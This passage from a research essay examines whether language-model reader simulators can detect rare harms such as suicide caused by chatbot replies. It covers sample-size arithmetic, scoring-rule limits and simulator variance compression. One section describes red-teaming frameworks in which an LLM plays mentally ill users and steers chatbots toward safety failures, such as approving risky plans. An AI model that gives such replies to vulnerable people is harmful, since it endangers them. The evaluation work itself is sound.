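Detecting a 1 per cent rise would take more people in each group than ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

A study that follows people for only a month needs more of them, because fewer die in that time. Detecting a reply that raised a reader's monthly risk from 10 to 13 in a million would take 20 million people per group. Ranking two dangerous replies takes even more. If one adds 1 in a million to the monthly risk and the other adds 3, the totals are 11 and 13 in a million, which are so close that a study comparing the replies directly needs about 47 million readers of each.

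These figures assume perfect measurement. If the measure wrongly records harm for 1 unaffected person in 1,000, the 3.1 million becomes 23 million, because the false positives add noise to both groups. If the records include only 1 death in 20, the 3.1 million becomes 62 million.

A simulator also makes a separate prediction for each text and each reader, and a single comparison of averages doesn't test any of them individually. Suppose researchers sort texts into 20 kinds and readers into 10, giving 200 combinations. Each combination needs its own 3.1 million readers, and each kind of reader needs a comparison group of the same size, for a total of about 650 million people. At the usual threshold, about 10 of the 200 tests would also raise a false alarm even if no text had any effect. A threshold strict enough to hold the chance of any false alarm to about 5 per cent would require 8 million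 people per group, or 1.7 billion in all.

A trial needs more people when their baseline risk is lower. If men's suicide rate is four times women's, detecting a 20 per cent rise takes about 1.9 million men per group but 7.7 million women. For people whose risk is 1 in 100 a year, it takes only about 43,000 per group. This is why researchers who run trials with self-harm as an outcome recruit people already at high risk, as the SPOT trial of suicide prevention did in the United States. The results apply to people like those in the trial, and are much weaker evidence about the far larger number of readers at ordinary risk.

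Researchers could collect less data by assuming that similar texts have similar effects on similar readers and pooling the results. This is standard practice and often reasonable. But the simulator is supposed to be useful because it can identify which texts and readers are alike in this respect, and researchers who pool the data would be assuming they already had that information, without testing it.

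### The same problem in engineering

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft, which was sometimes required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm that figure by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce a first failure. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer.

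Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found one exception. If a program receives only one input a month in normal use, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Studies of readers can't be sped up this way, because following a reader for a month takes a month, but they can follow many people at once.

Testing and repairing does not solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the faults left after each repair tend to cause failures less often. Red-teaming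 a chatbot probably works in much the same way, with early rounds finding the replies that often go wrong and missing those that go wrong for a few readers in a million.

The best-known version of the calculation concerns driverless cars. American traffic in 2013 killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they do better:

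- To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three with miles in place of people.
- To estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.
- To show a 20 per cent improvement with 80 per cent power, they would have to drive 11 billion miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years respectively. The figure of 8.8 billion miles follows from the fact that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 events of any kind. If a response occurs in 3 readers in a million, collecting 96 events would take about 32 million readers, even if nobody ever responds that way without reading the text.

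Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Companies have since driven many miles after release. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, had analysed more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. It reported an estimated 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

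The 220 million miles were enough because the effect was very large and because crashes with serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Texts probably affect suicide less than a change of driver affects crashes. Police reports record crashes, but death statistics don't record what people had read. Waymo's evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads. The equivalent for a reader simulator would be to use it to screen a real chatbot's responses and count the harm afterwards.

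Even with this much data, narrower questions are hard to answer. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, that covers about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall, 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The Austin result might reflect the city or chance. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to other roads. Similarly, a simulator that has done well on one chatbot's users may not do well on another's.

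### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini put the value of a clean record in a form that is easy to apply to readers. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore give even odds that the system will last as long again as it already has. If a million people have read a chatbot's replies without harm, the same formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the next million will also be unharmed, and about a 0.1 per cent chance that the next billion will be.

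An observer with prior knowledge could be more confident, but that confidence would come mainly from the prior knowledge. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe almost from the start that the system meets that target. A good track record of building such systems also helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known, the estimated chance that the eleventh fails is 1/12, which is a large risk when the system is meant to protect hundreds of millions of people.

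Some researchers think that calculations that assume no prior knowledge of a system's safety are too pessimistic. One contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* had co-written a later treatment of Kalra and Paddock's problem. He argued that engineers take many precautions when they build a car, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. But he agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. For aircraft software, that earlier confidence can rest on simple designs and long experience with similar products, but reader simulators have little of either.

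Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the tests are faithful, rather than whether there are enough of them. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what one can show depends on the system and the available evidence. A developer can run a reader simulator billions of times and use techniques such as importance sampling to steer the runs towards rare outcomes. This gives a precise estimate of what the simulator predicts, but no new information about what readers do.

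Their 1993 paper also explains why some engineers have an easier time. A bridge designer can load a test beam far beyond what it will carry in use, and learn from this about its behaviour under ordinary loads. Software has no such continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs that nobody foresaw. How much we can learn about harm to readers from studies of milder distress depends heavily on which of the two a reader resembles. Such studies can be somewhat informative if harm lies at the far end of a scale of distress, but much less so if it comes from an unlucky combination of person, moment and sentence.

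### Why average accuracy hides the error

Average log-likelihood, the score that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur, barely registers errors about rare responses. Log loss is the same score with its sign reversed, so lower is better, and a short formula gives the exact penalty for such an error. Suppose the true rate q of an outcome is 1 in 100,000, and the simulator's prediction p is 1 in a million for everyone. Compared with a perfect simulator, its expected loss per reader is higher by

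q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The first term is 0.00001 × 2.303, or 0.000023. The second is about −0.000009, because the simulator does very slightly better on every reader who isn't harmed. The total is 0.000014 nats, the unit of log loss when using natural logarithms.

If the same simulator also predicts whether the reader will ask a follow-up question, and it predicts 59 per cent when the true probability is 60, its average log loss is higher by about 0.0002 nats. That is roughly fifteen times the increase from understating the probability of suicide tenfold. A developer who chose between simulators by average log loss would therefore prefer one that made the suicide error to one that was off by one percentage point on follow-up questions. Training has the same bias, since it usually adjusts a model to reduce its average loss.

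The penalty for missing the effect of a text is even smaller. Suppose a reply raises monthly risk from 10 to 13 in a million, and a simulator ignores the text and predicts 10 in a million for every reader. Its log loss is only 0.0000004 nats worse than if it had predicted 13 in a million.

Counting deaths directly works much better for detecting large errors. Suppose researchers follow 350,000 readers. If the simulator's estimate of 1 in a million is right, there is only a 5 per cent chance of two or more deaths. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 86 per cent. A large study could therefore detect a tenfold error in the total rate, and national death statistics might reveal it without any study. The text's effect is a small difference on top of that total, and detecting it still takes millions of people.

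### Judging only the disasters

Judging simulators only on the rare cases that average scores neglect rewards exaggeration. For example, a reviewer might collect the conversations of people who later killed themselves and favor the simulator that gave suicide the highest probability, even if it overstated the risk for everyone. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, after the title of a 2017 paper by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues.

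Suppose one simulator correctly gives every reader a 3 in a million chance of harm, and another gives every reader a 50 per cent chance. On a reader who was harmed, the first has a log loss of 12.7 and the second 0.7, so the second scores better on every harmed reader in the reviewer's collection. Across all readers, however, the second simulator's average loss is 0.69, against 0.00004 for the first, and it would block every reply if used as a guardrail.

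Reviews of news reports and lawsuits include only people who came to harm. A developer who tuned a simulator until it flagged all the known deaths could not tell from those cases whether it had become more accurate or was only predicting death more often. The usual fix is to add readers who came to no harm and weight each one to stand for the similar readers left out. With 40 deaths among 40 million users, a reviewer might sample 4,000 of the others and count each one about 10,000 times. This saves a great deal of work and removes the reward for exaggerating the risk, but the small number of deaths still limits how precise the result can be.

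### What no score can measure

There is also a mathematical limit on what we can learn about extremes from scores when the outcome is a quantity, such as the height of a flood or the number of hours a reader stays distressed. A forecast of a quantity is a probability distribution, and a scoring rule is proper if the true distribution gets the best expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can score almost as well as the true distribution.

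The proof mixes two distributions. Let G be the true distribution of hours of distress, and let F be one with a heavier tail, meaning that as the hours increase, extreme values become more and more probable under F than under G, without limit. Now build a forecast that is almost all G with a tiny share λ of F, say one part in a billion:

(1 − λ) × G + λ × F

For ordinary durations, this forecast nearly matches the true distribution. At long enough durations, the share of F dominates, and the forecast overstates the probability of extreme distress by an arbitrarily large factor. Brehmer and Strokorb show that its expected score differs from the true distribution's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number. That difference approaches zero as λ does, but the tail stays wrong for every positive λ.

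Other features of the extreme tail behave the same way, such as the highest possible value and the index that describes how fast a heavy tail declines. In a mixture of two distributions, each of these features takes its value from the more extreme distribution, however small its share. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function gives its best expected score only to forecasters who report such a feature correctly. This is also true of scores that put extra weight on extreme values, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) later showed that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

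The theorem is about the limiting shape of a tail, but most rare harmful responses are yes-or-no events, such as whether a reader attempts suicide within a month. The probability of such an event is an average of ones and zeros, and Brehmer and Strokorb give the average, scored by squared error, as the simplest example of something a score can measure. In the example with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and a prediction of 1 in a million, the wrong prediction's expected squared error is higher than the correct one's by about 8 parts in 100 billion. That difference is tiny, but it would show with enough readers, so the obstacle for yes-or-no events is sample size.

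The theorem does matter to anyone who measures distress on a scale and extrapolates from common values to extreme ones, as extreme-value statistics does. The extrapolation depends on the shape of the tail, and a good score on the observed data doesn't guarantee that the shape is right. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that practical questions often concern less extreme quantities, such as the level that only 1 case in 1,000 exceeds, and that scores are better suited to these. They add that even a suitable score can vary so much from sample to sample that realistic samples are too small to compare forecasts.

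### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking a forecast's extreme predictions directly instead of using a single score. They choose a high threshold and test both occurrence, meaning whether outcomes exceed the threshold as often as predicted, and severity, meaning whether the outcomes above it are distributed as predicted.

Suppose a simulator predicts that, on average, 1 per cent of readers will be distressed for more than 48 hours after reading a text. The occurrence check tests whether about 1 per cent were. The severity check uses only the readers who were. For each of them, the simulator's forecast implies a median duration, given that the distress lasts more than 48 hours. About half of these readers should be distressed for longer than their own median, about 10 per cent for longer than their own 90th percentile, and so on for other percentiles.

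A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. If a simulator understates every probability beyond 48 hours by the same factor, its predicted spread above the threshold is still right, and only the occurrence check detects the error. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster whose predictions have the right overall distribution but are matched to the wrong cases. On average it predicts the correct number of extreme outcomes, but when one occurs, the forecast for that case is usually mild, so the severity check fails. A reader simulator could make this mistake by predicting the right number of badly distressed readers but picking out the wrong people, which would make it useless for deciding who should get a more careful reply.

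Allen and colleagues define tail calibration as a limit, as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Each increase in the threshold leaves fewer cases above it, so any real test has to stop while enough remain. A yes-or-no event has no range of outcomes above the threshold, so only the occurrence check applies. It compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted probabilities, and about 96 events are needed to know that ratio to within 20 per cent. Tail calibration uses the available cases better than an average score does, but it still needs enough of them.

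Weather forecasters have far more data on extremes than anyone has on harmful responses to text. Even so, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the three kinds of model it examined, from simple statistical formulas to flexible generative networks, was calibrated for extreme wind speeds in Britain. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training made the extreme forecasts more reliable but the ordinary ones worse. The penalty also requires observed extremes. The developer of a reader simulator could apply it to days of severe distress, which are common enough to measure, but would have very few suicides to train on.

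## How do current simulators handle extreme and harmful behavior?

Simulators do best on ordinary behaviour, such as answering a survey or reacting to an imagined situation at work. Even there, they often predict effects that real people don't show. Hullman and colleagues describe the largest check of this kind, in which Cui and colleagues used language models to simulate the participants in 156 randomly chosen experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, in the right direction and with statistical significance. But up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people were significant with simulated participants. On sensitive topics such as race and gender, the replication rate fell from 77 to 42 per cent.

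False effects are a serious problem for a guardrail because most texts do nothing to most readers. Suppose 5 replies in 100 actually upset people. A simulator with both of Cui's highest rates would flag 4 of those 5, along with 79 of the 95 harmless replies.

Simulated effects also tend to be too large, partly because of how psychologists measure them. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If two groups of people average 3.0 and 3.2 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.2, which by convention is a small effect. If simulated groups have the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.25, d is 0.8, a large effect. So a simulator whose answers vary too little will exaggerate d even when it gets the averages right.

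*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chiron, a model meant to correct this. Published papers give averages and spreads but rarely include each participant's answers, so the team edited language models' answers to 63 published experiments until each group's average, spread and treatment effect matched the human figures. They then trained an open model on the edited answers and tested it on 15 other experiments. They compared it with the same open model before this training and with three leading commercial and open models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash).

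| Test on 15 new experiments | Chiron | The four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in Cohen's d, 25 effects | 0.22 | 0.80 to 3.90 |
| Direction of the effect correct, 42 effects | 90.5 per cent | 78.6 to 83.3 per cent |
| Significant human effects also found, out of 53 tests | 20 | 29 to 31 |
| Null human effects also found to be null, out of the same 53 | 14 | 2 to 5 |

The three leading models had the largest errors in d, from 1.25 to 3.90, so their estimates of effect size were too inaccurate to be useful. Chiron is a large improvement, although the comparison of effect sizes uses only eight of the experiments. But Chiron's caution made it miss about ten real effects that the other models found, and for a guardrail, missing a text that affects people is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

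The method also depends on published human data. Ye and colleagues could train Chiron to give the right distribution of answers because experimenters had already measured it in people, but no experiment has measured how many readers of a given text go on to hurt themselves.

### Validate, then simulate

Many researchers argue for simulated participants using an approach that Kozlowski and Evans call "validate-then-simulate". They compare a model with people on some tasks and, if the match is good, use the model alone on related tasks. These can be quite different from the tasks tested. Binz and colleagues wrote that their model Centaur can predict behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Kozlowski and Evans also proposed simulating ethically risky studies, which could mean riskier versions of designs like the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards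 and prisoners.

A check of rare harmful responses would fit this proposal well. The developer would validate a reader simulator on surveys and mild experiments, then run it on the texts that no one is allowed to show to people at risk.

Hullman and colleagues explain why the second step doesn't follow from the first. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues, who worked out when a researcher can safely substitute a model's answers for people's. One condition is that the model must not have been trained on the test material. If its training data described a famous experiment, the model may simply reproduce the result, and its score will then overstate how well it does on new texts. Researchers seldom check for this. Of 53 studies in one review, only one tested models on scenarios new to them.

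The other condition is harder to meet. Even small errors in the simulator must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Suppose a text badly upsets 2 per cent of 900 ordinary readers and 20 per cent of 100 vulnerable ones, or 38 people in all. A simulator that predicts 3 per cent and 11 per cent also gives a total of 38, and its error for ordinary readers is only one percentage point. But it shrinks the gap between the two groups from 18 points to 8, so a developer who relied on it would give vulnerable readers too little protection.

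An analysis can be wrong even when the model labels it relies on are mostly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 per cent accurate replaced human ones. The resulting analysis was off by roughly 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

To learn whether the errors are related to vulnerability, a researcher needs real responses from vulnerable readers to the same texts. A researcher who had enough of those responses would hardly need the simulator. For texts that might lead to self-harm, it would be unethical to collect even the small human sample that Hullman and colleagues recommend, though roughly similar data sometimes already exist, such as suicide rates after widely publicised deaths.

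Partial agreement with human responses is still some evidence that a simulator will work on new cases. A simulator that predicts reactions to 500 frightening news stories will probably do reasonably well on another one. This evidence gets weaker as the new case differs more from the tested ones, and nobody has measured how much weaker it gets between predicting distress reported on a questionnaire and predicting suicide attempts.

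### What happens at the extremes

Variance compression is the tendency of simulated people to give more similar and less extreme answers than real people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured it in four public datasets by dividing the spread of simulated answers to each question by the spread of human answers. The median ratio was 0.49 in a collection of social science experiments, 0.58 in an American survey of about 2,000 people, 0.63 in a series of studies with people from the same pool, and 0.99 in an election survey. The 0.49 ratio came from a model that researchers had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments and tested on 40 others.

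Simulated readers can match the average response of real readers and still miss most of the extreme responses if they vary too little. Suppose distress after reading a text follows a bell curve, and readers are in danger when their distress is more than three standard deviations above the average. About 1,350 real readers in a million would pass that point. If simulated readers have the same average but half the spread, that point is six of their standard deviations above the average, and about one in a billion would pass it. Real distress may not follow a bell curve, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but any similar distribution would lose most of its extreme cases.

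A developer could avoid this error by asking the model directly for the probability of harm, instead of counting how many simulated readers pass the danger point. The developer would still need to check that probability, which raises the problem of tail calibration again.

Fine-tuning on human answers can restore most of the spread. In one dataset, it raised the median ratio from 0.63 to 0.93. In the bell-curve example, a ratio of 0.93 would leave about 630 dangerous cases in a million, still less than half the true number. The fine-tuned model also became worse at telling people apart, as the share of the variation between people that it captured on particular questions fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the simulated answers among participants would not change the average or the spread, although nearly every answer would then belong to the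 wrong person. A reader simulator with this fault would resemble the "misinformed" forecaster that Allen and colleagues constructed.

In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to build 500 digital twins from detailed profiles of American adults. They compared the twins' answers to ten questions about distrust of the health care system with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a study published in 2004. The twins chose the ends of the five-point scale less often, and their answers varied less on all ten questions. On whether medical records stay private, the standard deviation was 0.32 for the twins and 1.18 for the jurors.

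The comparison is imperfect, because the jurors answered two decades earlier and had less education on average than the people behind the twins. Opinions could have shifted in that time, but that is unlikely to explain why the twins' answers were so much more uniform. The twins also didn't always avoid extremes. On whether they receive high-quality care, their average was 1.42 on a scale where 1 means the least distrust, so at least 58 per cent of them must have chosen 1. The twins agreed with one another more than people do, wherever on the scale their answers clustered.

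Some models jump to extreme predictions when they should change gradually. Ye and colleagues described a person with three everyday habits and made the habits more orderly one at a time. At each stage they asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the person would enjoy keeping employee records. Chiron's predictions rose steadily from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. The open model they had built Chiron from gave 1.1, 1.1, 1.3 and then 5.0. A reader simulator that behaved like this might rate a reader as safe through several worrying messages and then predict near-certain harm after one more.

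Simulating more people doesn't remove these errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested 11 models on three survey questions and on Chinese social media reactions to a company's stock collapse. They measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers as they added simulated people. The distance stopped shrinking at around 50 to 100 people and stayed above zero because of systematic error, whereas for samples of real answers it kept shrinking towards zero.

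In one of their examples, a model's predictions got worse at the ends of a scale while its overall accuracy improved. The question was about the effect of immigration, and the researchers doubled the share of the available facts about each respondent that they gave the model, from 12.5 to 25 per cent. The model then predicted more individual answers correctly, but the share of people to whom it assigned "very good" fell from 6.6 to 3.5 per cent, when 10.8 per cent had actually chosen that answer. It assigned "very bad" too rarely both times.

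Evidence on how simulators handle harm to others comes mainly from tests with fictional characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time to play 800 characters from stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had language models score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models did worst on traits such as deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression.

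The largest drop in scores came between flawed characters and selfish ones, before the characters became malicious. This suggests that the models have trouble portraying ordinary self-interest, which is common among real users. However, language models assigned the scores, and they may judge villains differently from heroes, as the models playing the characters did. Someone planning violence may also have little in common with a villain in a novel, and a suicidal reader has even less, so the study provides little evidence about self-harm.

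### Why the extremes go missing

Researchers offer three explanations for why simulators compress and misplace extreme responses: the text models learn from, the preference training that follows, and too little detail about the person being simulated. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models produce an "average persona" because they learn by maximising the probability of a huge body of writing, which rewards common expressions and suppresses marginal ones. Their example is a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66), but chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, 14 compared their results with human data or earlier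 findings. All 14 checked the average, but only 9 checked the variance, and most of those found it lower than in people.

This explanation is incomplete. Learning from text doesn't force a model towards the average, because a model that predicted text perfectly would produce rare expressions as often as people do. But the incentive to get rare cases right is tiny. The simulator that understated the risk of suicide tenfold, for example, lost almost nothing on its average score. Extreme events also appear in writing at different rates than they occur in life. News articles about chatbots described far more deaths than suicide attempts, and people rarely write about the evenings when an upsetting text had no lasting effect. A model that learned from such writing might overestimate some harms and underestimate others.

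Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that raters prefer, which are usually helpful, polite and safe. Yi and colleagues blame this training for models' poor portrayals of villains, and Wu, Wu and colleagues suggest that safety filters removed extreme answers from their digital twins. Neither group tested its explanation by comparing a model before and after preference training.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, found in a preliminary test that a small model behaved more like real users before preference training and other late training than after. Results from the election survey are consistent with this. Simulated answers from GPT-3, which OpenAI released before preference training became standard, varied nearly as much as people's answers, whereas other researchers who simulated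 answers to the same American survey with ChatGPT found much less variation than in people. The two teams used different questions, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Ye and colleagues also attribute the leading models' errors to preference training, because the open model they adapted made smaller errors. But that model had probably had some preference training too, and it was the one that jumped to the ends of the scale. Preference training is therefore a likely cause of the narrow spread, but it is less likely to explain every error at the extremes.

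Giving a language model more information about a person improves its predictions somewhat. Ahn and colleagues measured how well GPT-4.1 predicted each person's departures from the average answer. It explained 0.1 per cent of the variation with no information about the person, 2.2 per cent with their demographics, and 4.4 per cent with their full record from earlier surveys. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.0 per cent, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question. So the records held useful information that the language model didn't use.

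Wang and colleagues found that a fifth of the available facts about a person carried about half of the predictive information, and that the choice of facts mattered more than their number. For self-harm, knowing about a recent crisis is likely to improve a simulator's predictions much more than knowing age or education, but chatbots often lack that information. Better descriptions would help a simulator identify the readers at risk, but would not necessarily lead it to produce the right number of extreme responses, as the immigration question showed.

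### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated person has more chances to behave unlike a real one in a conversation than when answering a survey question. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers on 165 customer service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, in which a chatbot has to work out what the customer wants and deal with it. Chatbot developers usually test on these tasks with a language model playing the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the same customers with the same chatbot, and also ran 31 different simulators.

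The chatbot succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Its failure rate was therefore about 40 per cent lower with the simulator that produced the highest success rate than with people. Most of the general-purpose models made the chatbot look better than it was.

The transcripts help explain why. Simulated customers gave all the necessary details at once, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the chatbot made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 29 per cent and 15 per cent of people's messages. The chatbot did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the instructions for their role.

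In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers tried to correct the simulator's faults by giving GPT-5 mini a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its estimates of how often the chatbot would succeed became less accurate.

The human data has limits too. The participants were mostly English-speaking Americans. They were also paid to play a part, so they may have been more patient than someone whose own flight was at stake. If so, the real gap is larger.

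Mehri and colleagues avoided role-play by starting from real conversations with chatbots. They extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, gave it to each of 24 simulators, and let the simulator talk to a chatbot. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, for example whether they gave background at the start or bit by bit. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

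On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the best simulators were about 0.25 from real users on coding and 0.41 on writing, while two matched groups of real users were 0.03 and 0.02 apart. The simulator that did best on writing had trained on conversations from the same source as the test. Most simulators resembled one another, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that they are right about people. A mixture of two simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either was alone.

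These studies cover flights, refunds, code and essays, so they can't be used to estimate how large the error would be for a person in crisis. But if simulators are too patient and cooperative when the worst outcome is a lost refund, a simulated person in distress may also be easier to calm than a real one.

### Simulated patients

Some researchers have built simulated users with serious mental health problems to test chatbots without exposing real patients to the chatbots. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance, agreement with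 a belief or approval for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm or violence.

The team ran each profile three times against nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Other language models scored the chatbots' replies for 13 kinds of risk. Replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania were the most worrying, while replies to psychologically healthy simulated users were much safer. Replies tended to get worse as a conversation went on, and newer chatbots mostly did better than older ones.

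Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, judging how concerning the chatbot's reply was and how realistic the exchange looked. Their scores for the replies correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, slightly better than one clinician's scores correlated with another's (0.41). The automated scorer is therefore about as good as a single clinician, though clinicians disagree considerably. The exchanges averaged 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and the clinicians called only 1 per cent of them clearly artificial.

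Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a similar tool that focuses on suicide risk. Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in level of risk, from none to immediate, and in openness about it. Three language models played these users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Six clinicians from Spring Health, which developed the tool, scored the chatbots' replies, with three clinicians on each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, pointed the user to human help, gave support and was honest about being an AI.

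These clinicians agreed with one another well, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge using the same scoring guide agreed with their consensus at 0.81. However, Bentley and colleagues report that the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism and for whether they conveyed the level of risk and openness in their profiles. A "high risk" user in the test may therefore not have seemed at high risk to a clinician.

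The two panels may have differed on realism because SIM-VAIL's raters judged single exchanges, while VERA-MH's read whole conversations of up to 20 turns, which gave them more chances to notice that something was off. If so, a high realism score for single exchanges is weak evidence that a simulated person stays realistic over a long conversation.

A third set of tests has 2,160 scenarios built from 18 reported cases of harm. This ties the simulated users to real events, which invented profiles cannot do. But a model generated the variations, an average of 120 per case, so they add no evidence about people beyond the original cases. The cases are also biased, like all such reports, towards the most severe and best documented harms.

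All three projects score the chatbot's reply, and none measures what a reader does next. Weilnhammer and colleagues came closest. They rewrote a single worrying reply to be safer and let the conversation continue, and the chatbot's later replies were also safer for at least five more exchanges. But a language model played the user, so the result only shows how chatbots respond to their own earlier messages. It doesn't show whether a real person would have been better off.

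Weilnhammer and colleagues write that their simulated users are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients", and that the scores are not predictions for individuals. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification. Clinicians' agreement that a reply has "high potential for harm" shows that they share a standard, probably a sensible one, but their judgment is a prediction about readers that nobody has checked against outcomes.

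The failure rate in SIM-VAIL's tests is not a lower bound on the rate in real use, although the paper describes its results as a "risk floor". Its simulated users were trying to provoke failures, and each conversation ended once one occurred. Ordinary users with the same conditions might meet such failures more or less often.

Developers can still use these tests to find faults without calibrated simulated users. If a chatbot praises a simulated user's plan to stop sleeping, a developer can read the reply, see that it is bad and fix the problem. The simulated user's message only has to be something a real person might write. Red-teaming works the same way, and simulation lets a developer try thousands of conversations that would be cruel to stage with patients.

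A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it depends on whether the simulated users were as difficult, confused and persistent as real ones. The customer service study suggests that they probably weren't. A developer who finds no bad replies in 810 conversations has learned something about how the chatbot behaves when Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the patient, but rather less about how it behaves with real patients.

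## Which milder outcomes can stand in for the harmful ones?

Suicide is too rare to check a reader simulator against, so a study can instead measure a proxy, which is a milder or more common outcome such as suicidal thoughts. A year-long study needs 3.1 million people per group to detect a 20 per cent rise in suicide deaths, but only about 47,000 to detect the same percentage rise in attempts among American adults, and about 7,700 for serious thoughts of suicide. A proxy is useful only if a text that changes it also changes the outcome that matters, in the same direction and by a predictable amount.

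### From distress to death

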